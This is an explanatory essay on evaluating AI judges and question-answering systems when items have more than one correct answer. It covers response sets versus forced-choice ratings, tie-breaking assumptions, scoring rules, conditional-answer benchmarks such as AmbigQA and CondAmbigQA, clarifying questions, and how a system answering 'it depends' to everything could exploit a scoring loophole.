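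Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, without rater error, forced choices determine θ* only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that every response set a rater could hold has its own answer on the form. A yes/no form becomes fully specified if raters are given a third option, "both are reasonable", and instructed to choose it whenever they would accept both. Labelling that option "maybe" would mix raters who are unsure because they don't know the safe dose with raters who know that the answer depends on the patient.

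The model also uses the same tie-breaking probabilities for everyone with the same response set for an item. These probabilities probably differ between real raters. A nurse and a software tester might both accept "safe" and "unsafe", but the nurse may be much more likely to choose "unsafe".

### How forced choices mislead about AI judges

An AI judge can reproduce people's forced choices without reflecting their views. Guerdan and colleagues give an example with one yes/no item and two judges, Z and W.

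| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Choice if both | Forced choices, yes–no | Accept "yes" | Accept "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | "no" | 40–60 | 50% | 60% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | "yes" | 40–60 | 40% | 100% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | "yes" | 50–50 | 50% | 60% |

Judge Z matches the human forced choices perfectly, so its KL divergence from them is 0. Judge W has the same response sets as the people but breaks ties the other way, which gives it a divergence of about 0.02, so a team going by KL divergence would choose Z.

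Comparing the share of raters who accept each rating reverses the order of W and Z. W's squared error is 0, and Z's is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. The preprint gives 0.01 for Z because it lists the share accepting "no" as 60%, but adding up the response sets gives 100%. The correction strengthens the example by widening the gap between W and Z.

The choice of judge can change decisions. A company might hide any reply that at least half of raters would accept calling toxic. If "yes" means "toxic" here, the human raters' response sets and judge W's reach that cutoff, but judge Z's don't. The cutoff is a policy decision, and a team that worries more about missing toxic replies than about hiding harmless ones could lower it to 20%. The team can make that choice openly only if it knows what raters would accept.

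### Nine models and eleven rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks. The judge chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets.

In the preprint, eight models each rated the items repeatedly, both as forced choices and as response sets. The tasks included judging the toxicity of comments, the fluency of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then measured how well each judge would decide which outputs to block and estimate what share of outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

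The models differed widely in how they broke ties between acceptable answers. The researchers measured this with β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another, so the models can't all break ties as people do.

In an example from the notes published with the study's code, the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, only fourth.

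The figure of 31% needs some care, though. It is the worst case and not the typical loss. More importantly, the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume a value of β for the human raters. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved. The share of people who would accept the positive option is then

share who chose it + β × share who didn't

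If 20% of raters called a comment toxic, and 30% of the other raters would also accept that label (β = 0.3), then 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 44%, of all raters would accept "toxic". If β is 0.5, the share rises to 60%, and a 50% cutoff would block the comment.

The researchers assumed the same β for every item in a task, which is implausible. If every rater calls "Good morning" non-toxic, a β of 0.3 implies that 30% of them would also have accepted "toxic". For the Cheesehead sentence, the true share might be much higher than 30%. The experiments therefore show that the choice of judge can depend heavily on how people break ties, but not how much a real team would lose.

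Some of the loss also had nothing to do with the human raters. In one comparison, the researchers set the human β to 0, so that people accepted only the rating they had chosen and their forced choices left nothing out. For summary fluency, choosing the judge by one standard measure still led to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 28 percentage points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The researchers had used forced choices to pick the judge but response sets to make the estimates, and the models' response sets differed from their forced choices. A team should at least test a judge with the same format it plans to use afterwards.

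When teams have only forced-choice ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions, using the KL divergence from the human ratings to the judge's. This did almost as well as using response sets until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The notes with the code instead recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure. It would be safer to rank the judges under several values of β and check whether the winner changes.

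### Cost and careless ticks

Response sets may take longer to collect. The notes with the code suggest that a yes/no item could become quicker to answer, since a torn rater no longer has to choose, but that a long list of options would take more thought. The study doesn't report measurements of either effect, and the notes recommend more research on how much time response sets take.

A team may not need response sets for every item. Guerdan and colleagues found that 100 items rated in both formats were enough to estimate how people break ties, and that the judge chosen with this estimate was almost as good as one chosen with complete response sets. But the human response sets in this test came from the assumed β, so nobody has yet shown that 100 items would be enough with real people, who may break ties differently from item to item.

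Fully specifying the task might also save money. In a simulation with 50 judges and 100 items, one rating per item on a fully specified task led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item on an underspecified one. Adding a third answer option would then be worth the cost unless it tripled the time per rating.

The limited evidence points against a more serious objection, that raters may tick everything to avoid thinking. In the study of sentence pairs by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators could choose several labels per pair, but each gave slightly fewer than one per pair on average. They had to explain every label, though, which made extra labels more work. Crowd workers with nothing to write might tick far more. The result also suggests another risk, that raters stop after finding one reasonable answer.

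According to the notes, careless ticks matter little because errors in human response sets leave the ranking of judges stable. The mathematics in the preprint supports this only under a condition, which fails in a simple example. Suppose a reply is clearly safe and every careful rater would accept only "safe", but 30% of raters lazily tick both boxes. A judge that never accepts "unsafe" has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. A judge that wrongly accepts "unsafe" 30% of the time has an error of 0 and ranks higher. Rankings stayed stable in the simulations because the judges' mistakes were random and unrelated to the raters' mistakes. Real judges and lazy raters could both lean towards accepting too much.

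Easy items can expose lazy raters here, as they can with an "unsure" option. A team can also ask raters to explain each extra tick in a few words, such as "unsafe if the user has kidney disease". This slows raters down but gives the team the condition that the item left out.

### Accepting any correct rating

Once a team knows which ratings of an item are correct, it has to decide how to score a system on that item. The simplest rule gives full credit for any correct rating. Guerdan and colleagues define a system's true performance this way and show in a simulation that scoring against a single gold label understates it, and that the gap grows as indeterminate items become more common. As long as the gold label is one of the correct ratings, the understatement follows from the definition, because accepting every correct rating can only add to the answers that get credit.

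The rule can also change which system looks better. Suppose a test has 80 clear yes/no items and 20 for which both answers are correct but only one is chosen as the gold label.

| | Clear items right | Gold labels matched on the other 20 | Score against gold labels | Score if either answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 72 | 10 | 82 | 92 |
| System B | 64 | 18 | 82 | 84 |

The gold labels produce a tie because B is better at guessing which of two correct answers the raters happened to prefer.

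Guerdan and colleagues also suggest ways to limit the error when the correct sets are only partly known. If a team knows that 20 of the 100 items are indeterminate but not which ones, all 18 of A's apparent mistakes could be on those items, so its true score is anywhere from 82 to 100. If the team knows which items they are, it can see that only 10 of A's apparent mistakes are on them, so the upper limit falls to 92 for A, and to 84 for B.

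One suggested way to find indeterminate items is to select those with rater agreement below some cutoff. This would miss an item for which every rater accepts both "safe" and "unsafe" but 80% choose "unsafe".

Under this rule, every system gets full marks on a yes/no item where both answers are correct, so the item no longer measures anything. But a set of three plausible diagnoses still rules out most wrong answers when there are hundreds of possible skin conditions.

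Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GrowLoop*, apply a looser rule to an AI judge that rates how human a chatbot's replies sound. Three experts scored 712 replies as 0, 1 or 2 and were unanimous on 364 of them (51.1%). The judge's score should match the experts' score on those 364 replies. It only has to be reasonable on the rest, and Lin and colleagues note that a reasonable score may be one that none of the experts gave.

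That is a fair point about a small panel, but it is hard for a judge to fail under this rule. The evidence that the judge was reasonable is two example replies. On one of them, the experts had given 0, 1 and 2, which covers every score on their scale. If the experts had instead ticked all the scores they found reasonable, the judge could have received credit for a score that was nobody's first choice, and a score nobody ticked would have counted as a mistake.

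Accepting any rating in the set makes sense for a judge that labels the ibuprofen answer "safe" or "unsafe", but much less sense for the chatbot that wrote the answer, because a plain "yes" may be correct for most users and still harm the person who asked.

### An answer for each condition

Under a stricter rule, the system must give every correct answer and say when each one applies. The idea goes back to *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), which found that more than half of 14,042 questions from a popular benchmark of factual questions were ambiguous. In its task, a system has to find every plausible answer and, for each one, rewrite the question so that only that answer fits.

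*Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, gives "Where is the telephone area code 571 located?" as an example of an ambiguous question. The user could want cities, counties or a general area, so one of the rewritten questions asks which cities use the code. The survey lists two measures for the task, F1 and BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference.

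Both measures have drawbacks for medical advice. Suppose the full answer to whether someone can take ibuprofen is yes for healthy adults, no for people with kidney disease and no for women in late pregnancy. A plain "yes" gives one answer, which is on the list, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.5, even though it could endanger two of the three groups. Scorers could avoid this by giving no credit for an answer without its condition. BLEU would penalise a system for writing "if your kidneys don't work well" when the reference says "if you have chronic kidney disease".

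*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer with a condition, the set of constraints that must hold for that answer to be correct. Its benchmark has 200 ambiguous questions, each with 20 Wikipedia passages and a list of answers with their conditions and supporting passages. Models that worked out the conditions before answering did 20% better than models that didn't, and giving models the conditions added another 5%. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the benchmark scores answers partly on their conditions.

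A person working alone needed up to 15 to 20 minutes to write this kind of answer key for a complicated question. Li and colleagues cut the average to 5 to 7 minutes by having GPT-4o draft the conditions and answers for people to correct. They argue that this also keeps the annotators' own views out of the key. But it may introduce GPT-4o's views, because people checking a draft can easily overlook a condition it omits. GPT-4o was also one of the best-scoring models on the finished benchmark, possibly in part because it helped write the key.

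Even a careful answer key can contain a wrong condition. Li and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking who was king of England in 1688, and answer James II until December and William III after that. William accepted the crown in February 1689, which counted as 1688 in England at the time because the year began in March. So whether William belongs in the answer depends on which calendar is used, and the example doesn't specify one.

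### Clarifying questions and "it depends"

When there are too many possible answers to list, a system can ask the user which one they need. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduces a dataset of 5,653 ambiguous questions, each paired with a clarifying question. It divides the work into three tasks: deciding whether a question is ambiguous, asking for clarification, and answering once the user has replied.

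The fairest way to credit a clarifying question is to score the advice it leads to. AI judges tend to mark down replies that ask a question, and comparing the wording with a reference question can penalize good questions that are phrased differently, as BLEU does. A team can instead write several user profiles, have a simulated user answer from each one, and score the final advice. "Do you have any kidney problems?" will lead to different advice for a healthy adult and a kidney patient, but "Could you give me more context?" might not if the user doesn't know what to mention.

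*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) similarly distinguishes clarifying questions that offer the user concrete interpretations from generic requests for detail. When the wording alone shows that information is missing, as it would in "Who won?", the reference answer is usually just a generic request. The paper excludes such items when it scores response quality, because their reference answers contain too little to compare responses with.

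Giving credit for stating conditions or asking questions creates a loophole, since a system could answer "it depends" to everything. A benchmark made up only of ambiguous questions, like CondAmbigQA, can't detect this, but one that also includes clear questions can. If a test has 80 clear questions and 20 conditional ones, and "it depends" earns a point only on the conditional ones, a system that always gives that answer will score 20 out of 100.

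*Chain of Condition* (2024) describes ConditionalQA, a dataset of 3,427 questions. Some of the questions state every fact needed to answer them, while others leave conditions open. A complete answer to the second kind has to name those conditions, not just say "it depends."

The choice of metric matters as well as the mix of ambiguous and clear questions. If more than half the questions in a test are ambiguous, as Min and colleagues found in theirs, a system that calls every question ambiguous has a recall of 1 and a precision above 0.5. Its F1 is therefore above two-thirds, even though it can't tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Reporting accuracy on the clear questions separately would reveal the problem, because the system would score zero on them.

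A team can also test each conditional item in several versions. For the ibuprofen question, one version doesn't mention the user's health, one says the user is a healthy adult, and one says the user has kidney disease. A good system answers the first by saying it depends on the user's kidneys or by asking about them, and it answers yes to the second and no to the third. A system that always says "yes" gets one version right, and so does one that always says "it depends on your kidneys". If the team gives credit only when all three replies are right, both of these systems score zero.
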